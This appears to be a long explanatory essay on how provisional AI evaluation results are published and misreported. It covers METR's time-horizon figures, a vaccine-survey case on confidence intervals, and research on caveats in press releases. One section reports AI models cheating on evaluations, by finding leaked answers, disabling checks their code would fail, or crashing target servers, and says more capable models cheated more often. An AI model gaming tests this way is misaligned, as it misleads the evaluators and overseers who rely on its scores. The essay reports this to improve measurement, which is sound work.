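# Publishing provisional AI evaluation results without misleading the people who use them

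## What makes an AI evaluation result provisional?

A published AI evaluation result is provisional if its publisher expects that it may change, or if nobody has yet validated the method behind it. An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it tends to behave. Evaluators give a model a set of tasks, score its output and report the outcome, usually as a percentage. AI laboratories, government institutes and independent groups often publish these results before they have settled the test, the scoring or even the version of the model.

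Publishing early can be reasonable, because new models appear every few months and a careful measurement helps few people once they have stopped using the model. But downstream users may see the number without ever learning what its makers knew about its weak points. These users are anyone who relies on a result without having produced it, often through a news report, a leaderboard, a citation or an AI-written summary. They also can't assume that the result meets a common standard. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2026, says that consistent practices for AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge".

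### The parts of an evaluation

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines most of the vocabulary. A task is a single problem with set inputs and criteria for success. Each attempt at a task is a trial, or run. A grader, which may be code, a second AI model or a person, applies the scoring rule. The transcript is the full record of a run. When the model has to act and not just answer, evaluators run it in a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and lets it work over many steps. A score for an "agent" therefore measures the model and the scaffold together.

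SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that anyone can reuse. The model receives bug reports from popular software projects and tries to fix the code. The grader then runs each project's own tests. A fix passes only if the failing tests now succeed and the tests that already passed still pass. The score is the share of tasks passed.

Even a simple percentage depends on how evaluators choose to measure success. An agent that succeeds on 75% of runs has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three runs, and about a 42% chance of succeeding all three times. Evaluators publish all three kinds of figure.

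The publishers of evaluation results have different positions and motives. Laboratories report scores for their own models. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) run their own tests, as do independent evaluators such as METR, which is known for estimating how long a task AI models can complete. Benchmark maintainers manage the tasks and often a public ranking. According to NIST, the users of results include developers, evaluators, practitioners and buyers of AI systems. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) adds policymakers and the general public.

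### How a result can be immature

The most obvious reason a result is provisional is too little data. Anthropic advises teams building an agent to begin with 20 to 50 tasks, which is sensible in-house, where early changes to a product have large effects, but so few tasks make a poor public measure. A model that passes 18 of 30 tasks scores 60%, with a margin of error of about 18 points; with 500 tasks, the margin would be about 4. Running each task only once adds more noise, because a model's output varies between runs even with its randomness setting at zero.

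A score also depends on elicitation, the effort evaluators make to draw out a model's best performance through prompts, tools and settings. Suppose an evaluator tests a model on advanced mathematics with its reasoning effort set low, and a second team gets a much better score by raising the setting. The first result reflected the setting as much as the model. Evaluators can also err in the other direction, by adjusting their prompts on the same tasks they will later report. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists this among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The guide, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links government AI institutes in ten jurisdictions, suggests as a rule of thumb using 70 to 80% of the tasks for tuning and keeping 20 to 30% unseen for the final score. On a benchmark of 100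 tasks, that leaves 20 or 30 to report on, which can be too little data.

A result can be provisional because the model itself is unfinished. For example, a laboratory might test a model in March, train it for two more months and release it in May under the same name. The March score may be accurate and still describe a model that no customer can use. Even after release, a score may not hold for every customer, because providers may run the same model with different settings and get materially different performance. The International Network therefore wants evaluators to record both the version and the provider.

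Scores that nobody has reviewed can be too high or too low. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical computer work, found tasks that asked for a script without saying where to save it, though the grader checked one particular location. A capable agent could fail because of this omission. Anthropic reports that in another test its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy that gave the customer a better outcome than the expected answer did, and the grader marked it as a failure.

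The opposite error, crediting a model for work it did not really do, has drawn more attention. Hamin and Edelman of CAISI described it in November 2025 as evaluation cheating, in which a model exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator built it, so that success is no longer evidence of the skill. They distinguish two forms. In solution contamination, the model obtains the answer, for instance by finding a walkthrough of a hacking exercise online. In grader gaming, it satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the intended work, for instance by disabling the checks that its code would otherwise fail.

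To see how often this happened, CAISI used AI models to review its past transcripts, as NIST's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes. Each reviewer model received the transcript, a list of known tricks for that benchmark with examples, and details of the intended solution. It rated its confidence in each suspected case from 1 to 10, and CAISI counted the cases that averaged 5 or more across reviewers. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, 0.3% of all runs succeeded through cheating. On SWE-bench Verified, the figures were 0.1% for contamination and 0.2% for grader gaming. On CAISI's internal CVE-Bench, where models are supposed to exploit a specific software flaw, 4.8% of runs succeeded by crashing the target server instead.

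These rates are lower bounds, and most are small. But a rate of 4.8% of runs means that nearly five points of the average score on that benchmark came from the wrong skill, which could easily exceed the gap between two competing models. The effect has been larger elsewhere. NIST's *AI models can cheat on evaluations?* includes an earlier finding by the testing company Scale AI, which blocked models' access to a website that hosted many benchmark answers and saw performance drop by about 15%. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks, on which only cheating could succeed, and found that some leading models cheated in a majority of cases. More capable models generally cheated more often, so a scoring method that worked for one generation of models may not work for the next. Whether the model "meant" to cheat makes no difference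 here, because either way the evaluation measured something other than what the evaluator intended.

A correctly scored test may still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability or risk that its makers say it measures. Wilson and colleagues give an example from hiring software. A common test counts a tool as unfair if it selects any group at less than 80% of the rate of the most-selected group. Law and tradition support that threshold, but Wilson and colleagues know of no empirical evidence that 80% captures unfairness better than 70% or 90% would. Applying the rule correctly, even to a million applications, would not provide that evidence.

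A good benchmark can also become saturated over time, meaning that its tasks become too easy to measure the strongest models or tell them apart. On SWE-bench Verified, scores rose from 40% to more than 80% in a year. Near the top of the scale, a lead of 98% to 96% on 100 tasks is a difference of only two tasks. Those two may be defective, because a task that strong models fail on every one of many attempts is more often broken than hard. Unlike the other weaknesses, saturation can affect a method that was once fully proven but no longer suits the models being tested.

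Finally, a result may be provisional because nobody outside the laboratory has checked it. Until someone else reproduces a laboratory's score for its own model, readers must rely on the laboratory's own account. Reproducing the score requires the settings, the code version and the full transcripts as well as the headline figure. In 2026 NIST launched an outside testing programme that uses data withheld from the models in advance, starting with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

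### Why a confidence interval is not a maturity label

The usual way to express doubt about a number is a confidence interval. A 95% confidence interval is a range that evaluators calculate from their data, using a procedure that would capture the true value 95% of the time if they repeated the same measurement many times. The margin of error is half the width of this range. The 95% rate holds only if the method behind the number is sound.

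Evaluators also have to decide what quantity they are estimating. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the larger universe of similar questions. The uncertainty interval for the larger universe is wider because it also accounts for chance in which questions the benchmark's makers picked. As a result, two models can differ clearly on the benchmark's own questions without differing clearly on the larger universe.

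Many results are reported without an interval. In their review of studies on the fairness of hiring tools, Wilson and colleagues found that 75% of results came without any estimate of variability. Adding those estimates would help, but only with one kind of uncertainty. Risk scientists separate chance variation, which never goes away entirely, from lack of knowledge, which further research can reduce. They recommend that anyone who reports a probability also rate the knowledge behind it as strong, moderate or weak. Even an honest and careful study may get a weak rating because it had little evidence to work with.

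A maturity label is a short mark, such as "preliminary" or "in development", that indicates how settled a published result or its method is. A case from official statistics in which the true value later became known shows why a confidence interval cannot take the label's place.

In 2020 the US Census Bureau started the Household Pulse Survey, an experimental product for quickly tracking life during the pandemic. Each wave collected about 75,000 responses, which is very large for a survey. From January 2021 it asked people whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine. Health authorities were also counting the doses given, so the survey's estimates could be checked against something close to the true figure.

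For the wave of 28 April to 10 May 2021, the survey estimated that 74.6% of adults had received at least one dose, with a 95% margin of error of 0.6 points. In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) put the actual error in mid-May at 14 points, more than twenty times as much. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported a gap of 18.2 points in *Sociodemographic Factors Associated with Receipt of COVID-19 Vaccination*. CDC analysts compared the survey with the count for the middle of the wave as it stood at the time, whereas Bradley and colleagues used the count for the end of the wave, after late reports had come in.

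The survey had already been inaccurate in March, when the CDC's *Comparison of COVID-19 vaccination coverage estimates from the Household Pulse Survey* compared it with two much smaller surveys by the research organisations Ipsos and NORC.

| Survey, 2021 | Respondents | Estimate | Stated 95% interval | CDC's count | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household Pulse, 3–15 March | over 60,000 | 34.0% | 33.5–34.5% | 26.3% | +7.7 points |
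| Ipsos, 5–8 March | about 1,000 | 25.7% | 22.9–28.7% | 25.0% | +0.7 points |
| NORC, 11–15 March | about 1,000 | 36.0% | 32.4–39.6% | 29.3% | +6.7 points |
| Household Pulse, 28 April–10 May | 77,946 | 74.6% | 74.0–75.2% | 56.4% | +18.2 points |

Small samples don't guarantee accuracy, as the NORC figure shows, but the large sample made a wrong answer look certain. Suppose, as an invented example, that 60% of adults have had a vaccine, and that 10% of vaccinated people reply to a survey, against 5% of everyone else. If the survey invites 300 people, 18 vaccinated and 6 unvaccinated people reply. It reports 75%, with a margin of about 17 points, so its interval still contains the true figure. If it invites a million people, 60,000 vaccinated and 20,000 unvaccinated people reply. It again reports 75%, but with a margin of 0.3 points, so its interval no longer contains the true figure. The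 extra 79,976 replies remove almost all of the random error but none of the bias caused by the difference in response rates.

Bradley and colleagues use a formula for this:

error = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ

Here N is the size of the population, n is the number of respondents, and σ measures how much answers vary across the population. The first factor, ρ, is the correlation between a person's answer and whether the survey recorded that person at all. It is close to zero in a properly random sample. With 255 million adults and 75,000 respondents, the middle factor is about 58, and σ is about 0.49. Ignoring the weights that statisticians apply to correct a sample, a correlation of only 0.005 produces an error of 14 percentage points. No one would notice a correlation that weak by looking at the data. By May, the survey was only as accurate as a random sample less than 1% of its size.

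The Census Bureau could reach only the roughly 80% of addresses for which it had an email address or mobile number, and about 7% of the people it contacted took part. In a late March wave, people with no more than a high-school education made up 14% of respondents but 39% of adults. The Bureau corrected for education and race, but the survey still overestimated vaccination. Bradley and colleagues suspect that politics and rural residence, for which it did not correct, contributed. The error grew over the spring, so the survey also exaggerated the speed of vaccination. Xiao-Li Meng, a co-author, argued in the Harvard Gazette's *2 early vaccination surveys worse than worthless thanks to ‘big data paradox’* that such a survey can be worse than none, because without one researchers at least know that they don't have the answer.

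AI benchmarks are open to the same mistake. If a grader counts a crashed server as a successful hack, running the benchmark ten times as often cuts the margin of error to about a third but leaves the undeserved points in place. The Household Pulse figures carried both a margin of error and the word "experimental". Only the word related to the actual problem, and it didn't indicate the size or direction of the error. The CDC's analysts gave their readers far more information by printing the gap itself.

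### Three questions for a reader

Readers of a published figure need to know how noisy it is, how proven its method is, and whether its publisher expects it to change. These properties can vary independently, as the vaccine figures show. The Ipsos survey was noisy, with an interval nearly six points wide, but it used a panel that Ipsos had run for 12 years. Household Pulse had almost no noise, but its method was new to the Census Bureau. The CDC's count had no sampling noise because it was a tally of reported doses, but it was certain to change as late reports arrived. The total for a given day in April 2021 rose by 5 to 6% over about 40 days.

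The noise in an AI evaluation result depends on the number of tasks and runs, and a confidence interval describes it well. How well proven the method is depends on elicitation, scoring, construct validity, saturation and outside checks, which the interval doesn't cover. Whether the figure will change depends on the publisher's plans, such as retesting once the final model is out or repairing a faulty grader. The word "preliminary" could refer to any of these. If the problem is the grader, a reader who takes the word to mean "noisy" will wait for more runs, which won't fix it.

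## What happened to the warnings on METR's time-horizon figures?

In February 2026 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 14.5 hours. Eleven days later METR cut the figure to about 12 hours, after finding a mistake in its calculation. The estimate had a very wide confidence interval, and METR's staff had already warned against several ways of misreading it. Many other people repeated the number, so we can check which of the warnings they included.

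### How METR calculates a time horizon

A time horizon expresses a model's test results as a length of human work. METR's web page for the figures, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, defines the 50% horizon as the task length at which METR predicts a model will succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, but the model usually works several times faster.

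The calculation starts with 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which would take a person from a second to more than 20 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them against the clock and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.) If nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, a researcher usually estimates how long it would take. Most of the longest tasks have only estimated times. When METR released this set of tasks in early 2026, it had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks it thought would take eight hours or more.

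The model then attempts each task six to eight times, and METR scores every attempt as a pass or a fail. Staff check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve that links the length of a task to the model's chance of completing it:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task and p is the model's chance of success. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and turns zero into 0.5. The expression inside it is zero when t equals h, so h is the 50% horizon. β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A program searches for the values of h and β that make the model's actual passes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so that the family doesn't dominate the fit.

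On METR's curve, the odds that a model succeeds at a task of length t are (h/t)^β, where h is the model's 50% horizon and β sets how steeply the odds fall as tasks get longer. METR's corrected figures for Opus 4.6 imply an h of about 12 hours and a β of about 0.6. The model's odds on a one-hour task are then 12^0.6, or about 4.4 to 1, which is an 82% chance of success. The chance is 60% on a six-hour task and 40% on a 24-hour task. Because the curve falls so gently, the 80% horizon is only about 70 minutes. Readers who take "12 hours" to be the length of task the model can do dependably therefore overestimate that length about tenfold, even if they count 80% success as dependable.

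METR computes the confidence interval with the bootstrap, a resampling method. A program draws task families at random from the existing ones, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. It does the same with the tasks in each family and the attempts at each task, then fits the curve again. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the values of h form the interval. The interval shows how much the horizon might have differed if METR had picked different tasks of the same kind. It doesn't account for errors in the human times or for the possibility that the curve has the wrong shape.

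### The warnings already in place

On 22 January 2026 Thomas Kwa, a lead author on the March 2025 paper that introduced the measure, published a list of common misreadings for METR. Kwa wrote that many people overstated the precision of the figures and drew conclusions that the evidence didn't fully support. Kwa's example was Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa had "no idea" whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and saw little sense in caring whether a new model was 10% or 20% ahead of the last one.

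Other items on the list concerned what the number measures. A time horizon isn't how long a model can work unattended. It applies mainly to software and research tasks, and horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. A 12-hour horizon also doesn't mean people can hand over every task shorter than 12 hours, because some work is only worth automating if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time.

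The list appeared in METR's *Notes*, a series described as "rough/unpolished research updates and speculation", so METR's frankest guidance on its best-known product was outside its main research output. METR also makes several of the same points in the questions and answers on the chart's page, including the difference between contractors new to a project and professionals who know it well. But a reader who saw only a screenshot or a headline would have seen neither the list nor those answers.

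METR's next update, version 1.1, showed how much the figures depended on the choice of tasks. Released soon after Kwa's note, it enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, in some cases because the instructions were confusing or the scoring was faulty. The time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that for one version of the older GPT-4 fell by 57%. The doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR cautioned that the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two versions measured slightly different things. A LessWrong post, *metr time horizons now 10x year*, nevertheless took the update as confirmation that progress had sped up.

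### Fourteen and a half hours, then twelve

METR added Opus 4.6 to the chart on 20 February with a time horizon of about 14.5 hours and a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 98 hours. Five days later, Coast FM's news report *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described the reaction as going "from feverish to panicked".

METR then found a mistake in its use of regularisation, a common technique for stopping a fitted curve from taking an extreme shape. Its program subtracted a penalty, based on the square of β, from the quantity it was maximising, and so chose flatter curves than the data supported. For a strong model, most of the evidence comes from shorter tasks on which it usually succeeds. A flatter curve through those results reaches 50% at a longer task length, and there were too few long tasks to correct this. The penalty therefore lengthened the horizons of the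 strongest models and tended to shorten those of weak ones.

On 3 March METR made the penalty too small to matter. The horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, and the figure for Opus 4.6 fell to 11 hours 59 minutes, although the model's results had not changed. In a dated log on the chart's page, METR described the change as correcting "a regularization mistake that affected our measurements". The entry gives neither the old figures nor the new ones, so someone who had read "14.5 hours" elsewhere could learn from it that the measurements had changed, but not by how much.

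Alexander Barry of METR followed with a much fuller account on 20 March, which tested how much other reasonable choices would change the results. Opus 4.6's result was the most sensitive to these choices because the model was closest to the limit of what the tasks could measure.

| Analysis of Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| As published on 20 February | about 14.5 hours |
| After the correction of 3 March | 11 h 59 min |
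| Treating every task under 15 minutes as passed | about 9 hours |
| Adjusting for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Using only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the same adjustment | 5 h 20 min |

The 9-hour figure is the oddest, because the horizon drops by a quarter even though passing every short task would be a better performance than the real one. The model had occasionally failed very easy tasks, and the program could fit those failures only by flattening the whole curve. Without them, the curve can be steeper, so it reaches 50% at a shorter task length.

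The private-task figure matters because a model might have seen public tasks during training. About 15% of the tasks are public, and for most models leaving them out changes the 50% horizon by no more than 5 to 10%. For Opus 4.6, leaving them out cut it by 40%. Almost all of the drop came from a few machine-learning problems on which Opus 4.5 succeeded at most half the time and Opus 4.6 nearly always. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Barry suspects that the drop just shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

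Errors in the human times are harder to correct. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The longest task times are therefore likely to be partly overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the best models. Barry corrected for this by adding more noise, measuring how much the horizon grew, and extrapolating back to zero noise. The method is rough, and Barry urged readers not to rely heavily on the results.

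The errors also don't all run in one direction. METR leaves people who tried a task and failed out of its average times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for them, which raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.

The corrected interval, 5.3 to 66 hours, contains every figure in the table, though partly because it is so wide. Readers could not have told from it that the next change would come from a mistake in the method, or that most of Barry's alternatives would give lower figures.

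### What later reports kept and lost

Fewer than ten second-hand reports follow. They aren't a random sample, so they can show how a warning gets lost or survives, but not how often either happens.

None of the five reports on Opus 4.6 known to date from after 3 March repeated the old figure. The most faithful was Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), published two days after the correction. Cotra gave the horizon as about 12 hours, included the interval, and explained that there were few very long tasks and that their completion times were often guesses. Cotra also reported that the model solved 14 of the 19 software tasks thought to take more than eight hours at least once, and four of them reliably, which is more informative than the 12-hour figure. But Cotra works at METR, so this report is poor evidence of how outsiders treat METR's figures.

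An article about that post, *AI Forecaster Ajeya Cotra Says Agent Capabilities Are Doubling Every 3.5 Months*, presented the same result under the heading "From 5-Hour Tasks to 12-Hour Tasks in 10 Weeks", which did not mention the 50% success rate.

A summary from 2 April, *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), used the corrected figure of 12 hours and kept the words "50%-success", but left out the interval. It wrongly attributed the figure to an earlier study of 12 models on 170 tasks, when it came from the later set of 228 tasks. It also said that models were solving eight-hour tasks "in under two hours", although METR doesn't publish exact figures for how long models take.

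Writers were more likely to repeat the warning that the tasks were running out. Lee (2026) put it in the title, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, and added underneath that the most famous chart in AI "might be obsolete soon". *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, a newsletter explainer, gave the 12-hour figure and said this was close to the most METR could measure, under the heading "We've just lost our yardstick". Both writers had a reason to keep this warning, because it was the news they were reporting.

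Two other pages still give 14.5 hours, though they may date from the eleven days when that was METR's current figure. AI Newspaper Today's *Claude Opus 4.6 Goes Exponential on METR Benchmark, Completing 14-Hour Human Tasks* explains in its text that the horizon refers to success "roughly half the time", but its headline states without qualification that the model completes such tasks.

The *AGI Progress Journal* went further and used the figure to calculate how fast horizons were growing. It compared 870 minutes for Opus 4.6 with 394 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released 56 days earlier, and concluded that horizons were now doubling every 49 days. It also predicted that a model would reach 60 hours in July 2026. Yet the lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6 was about 360 minutes, below the figure for GPT-5.2. As Kwa had pointed out, comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise than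 their separate intervals suggest, but they are not nearly precise enough to support a doubling time of 49 days.

Some accounts also wrongly used the word "reliably". Feedbagel's *METR Research Shows Frontier AI Task-Completion Capabilities Doubling Every Few Months* described the measure as the length of tasks that models "can reliably complete". It copied the phrase from the post it was summarising on LessWrong, a forum where many readers know METR's work well.

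### "At least" 16 hours

On 8 May METR added an early version of another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview. This time it gave the horizon as "at least" 16 hours and added a notice to the chart's page: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." The suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours and few close to that length, so METR had almost no data for fitting the right-hand end of the curve.

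METR had published a best guess for Opus 4.6 in February, with a range around it, but in May it gave only a lower bound for this model and declined to estimate how much higher the time horizon was.

The only example here that reuses the Mythos figure omits "at least", and so presents METR's lower bound as an estimate. A passage on the page of *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, apparently a reader's comment, discussed a system "that succeeds at 16-hour tasks 50% of the time". The writer kept the success rate and observed that 50% is very useful if a person checks the output and disastrous if it goes straight to a customer. Unlike most of the errors above, omitting "at least" makes the model look weaker than METR had reported.

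### Could better warnings have solved the problem?

Sydney Von Arx, a member of METR's technical staff, told MIT Technology Review that people were "reading too much into the graph". The journalist Derek Thompson opened a guide to the graph's main misreadings with that remark. Kwa, also at METR, told the same magazine that the caveats would disappear in the hype whatever METR did.

The examples support what Kwa said about the interval, which headlines and short summaries dropped. But reports often kept the 50% success rate in the body, and the warning about the limits of the tasks was twice the main story. METR also had options it didn't use, such as rounding its figures. "4 hours 49 minutes" suggests a precision that Kwa explicitly denied, and "somewhere between 2 and 20 hours" would have been difficult to quote without the uncertainty.

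Some critics think the chart measures the wrong thing, which no caveat could fix. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* focuses on the tasks in the original study that METR had rated as "messy", meaning that they shared more of the complications of real work. None of the models tested at the time succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. On this argument, that result should have been the headline, because METR had accepted that these tasks were closer to real software engineering. *The latest AI scaling graph*, published in the newsletter of the AI critic Gary Marcus, directs its complaint more at readers, because social media posts about the original paper made claims about tasks in general that the paper had not made.

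*How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks then lay in the range that mattered for the leading models, so one or two more successes could lengthen a model's horizon considerably. Most of the 14 were cybersecurity exercises and machine-learning jobs, which AI companies deliberately train their models to do.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also questioned the use of human time as a measure of difficulty. The paper reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that it hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart. Fithian proposes publishing each horizon with diagnostic plots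 that let readers check whether human time is a good guide to difficulty.

METR has conceded much of this. It acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that models do worse on messier ones. Barry calls human time "a very imperfect proxy" for difficulty, and Kwa agrees that it is hard to stop automatically scored tasks from overstating real-world performance. But Kwa defends the long-run trend. Horizons have grown from seconds to hours, so an error of a factor of two or three in any one figure barely changes the slope. Whether the early model GPT-2 had a horizon of half a second or three seconds makes little difference.

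ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports this defence: doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, even though a systematic error in the human times could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The trend is less reliable over short periods, because the switch to version 1.1 alone shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. The defence also doesn't apply to the figure most people quoted, the horizon of a single new model.

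A warning could therefore address only some of the critics' objections. The short phrases "software tasks only" and "half the time" would prevent two of the worst misreadings, but no wording can make up for a shortage of long tasks.

### Longer tasks in November 2026

METR addressed that shortage on 20 November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results on a new and harder set of tasks. The best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The May notice about measurements above 16 hours applied to the old tasks, so it doesn't rule out the new figure. Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon was also measured on the old tasks, so dividing 27 by 12 would not give a sound growth rate. The *AGI Progress Journal*'s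 forecast of 60 hours by July still looks badly wrong.

METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who was about to join UC Berkeley, welcomed the broader tests and said much more work was needed.

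This time METR put a warning in the title, and the contrast between checkable work and judgement appeared in headlines. Newsroom America's headline ended "but Lag on Judgment". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, ended the headline similarly and reported that most of the human times in the new set were estimates, but never mentioned that the horizon refers to success half the time. If the "week" in that headline came from the 27-hour figure, it was rounded up from three and a half working days. Both reports gave the original chart a doubling time of about four months, but METR's original figure was seven.

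The day after METR's post, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from the METR chart with data on real work inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These extrapolations were not METR's own measurements, and Kwa had warned in January against extending the trend to very long projects. Naam's comparison suggests how large the errors can be when people ignore that advice. Faisal reported both ratios but listed the companies in the opposite order, so a reader would match each ratio with the wrong company.

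## Do warnings survive as results pass from source to source?

The reports that reused METR's figures were a small, unsystematic sample. Researchers have studied the same problem with larger samples in health and science reporting, looking at one stage at a time, such as press releases, news stories, later citations, conversations or AI summaries. Most compared each new version with the original text. None studied AI evaluation results, so their percentages don't transfer directly, though some of the causes they found probably do.

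A warning can fail to reach a reader in three ways. A writer may drop it, as many reports did with METR's confidence intervals. A writer may reword it so that the result sounds stronger, as when "half the time" became "reliably". Or a writer may repeat the number but not the warning, which is in a different document, as happened with the list of misreadings in METR's *Notes*. Shortening a warning may stop writers from cutting it, but it won't help if the warning is in a different document.

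### Press releases

Universities send journalists short press releases about much of their new research, and many news stories draw heavily on them. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases issued by 20 leading UK universities in 2011 with the health-related studies they described and 668 related news stories.

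They looked for advice that was more direct than the paper's, for causal claims based only on correlations, and for conclusions about people drawn from animals, cells or simulations. They graded causal claims on a seven-point scale, on which "might increase cancer risk" ranks below "can increase cancer risk", which ranks below "increases cancer risk".

| Type of exaggeration | Press releases with it | News stories with it, if the release had it | News stories with it, if the release did not |
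|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Causal claim from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusion about humans from non-human research | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Journalists added some exaggeration, but most of it was already in the press release. Multiplying the rates by the numbers of stories suggests that roughly 70 to 85% of the exaggerated stories followed an exaggerated release. The study can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the stories, because an exciting result might lead a press officer and a journalist to exaggerate independently. It also measured exaggeration against the published paper, which can itself be exaggerated.

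Sumner and colleagues mainly measured the weakening of warnings. Explicit caveats were rare in the press releases, so journalists had few to drop. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (*Claims of causality in health news*, 2019) ran a randomised trial with nine UK press offices to find out what happens when a release does contain a caveat.

The press offices sent in 312 draft releases shortly before publication, and the researchers randomly assigned each to one of four groups. In one group, they suggested changes to the headline and main claim to match the strength of the evidence, such as using "may" or "is associated with" for a correlation. In another, they suggested an explicit statement about causation, for example that an observational study could not show that wine causes cancer. A third group got both changes. In the control group, they only swapped an irrelevant word, such as "beverage"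 for "drink". The offices could reject any suggestion. Two researchers who didn't know which group each release was in then coded the resulting 2,257 news items.

When Adams and colleagues compared the groups as randomised, 15% of news items contained a statement about causation if the researchers had suggested one, against 10% if they hadn't. That difference could easily be due to chance. The test was also not very sensitive, because press offices accepted only 59% of the suggested statements and many had started writing their own. So the groups ended up too similar, with a statement in about 40% of the final releases in the groups with suggestions and about 17% in the others.

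The result is much clearer when the releases are sorted by what they finally contained. When a release included a statement about causation, 20% of the news items did too, compared with fewer than 1% when it didn't. This comparison is no longer randomised, so press offices that accept caveats may differ in other ways from those that refuse them. But the link is plausible, since journalists work from the releases. The evidence suggests that a caveat rarely appears in the news unless it is in the release, and that four out of five news items will leave it out even then.

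Caution survived more often when it was part of the main claim. Among observational studies, 64% of news stories made a cautious main claim if the release did, compared with 34% if it didn't. For headlines, the figures were 56% and 23%. A journalist who copies a sentence will probably copy the "may" inside it, but can delete a separate caveat without rewriting anything. But "may" tells readers far less than a sentence explaining what the study couldn't establish. Caution within a claim can also be lost, as when someone removed the "at least" from METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview.

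Researchers and press officers often worry that caveats will reduce coverage. The trial found no sign of a large drop: 53% of releases in the groups with suggested statements got into the news, against 56% in the others. When releases were grouped by whether they actually contained a statement, 66% of those with one got coverage, against 52% of those without. In the 2011 sample, Sumner and colleagues found that 69% of releases with caveats about causal claims got coverage, against 51% of those without, though few releases had such caveats and the difference was just short of statistical significance. Exaggerated releases got only slightly more coverage than those without exaggeration, and that difference wasn't statistically significant either.

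Press offices can change their habits without an experimental intervention. In 2014 and 2015, under 10% of the releases about observational studies from the trial's press offices contained an explicit causal caveat. In the drafts they sent for the trial, before the researchers edited them, the share was over 30%. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, also reported a fall in overstated causal claims after the earlier research became public.

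All of this evidence concerns health research, where a press office usually stands between the scientists and the journalists. An AI laboratory typically announces scores for a product it sells, and readers often take the number straight from a chart. Busy writers probably reuse the wording in front of them in both settings. But the 20% survival rate comes from one kind of caveat in one kind of news, so it isn't a reliable estimate for AI results.

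### News stories

During the COVID-19 pandemic, journalists could mark a study as provisional with one word, "preprint." A preprint is a research paper posted online before other scientists have formally reviewed it, so readers who know the word can infer that the findings are less settled than those of a reviewed paper.

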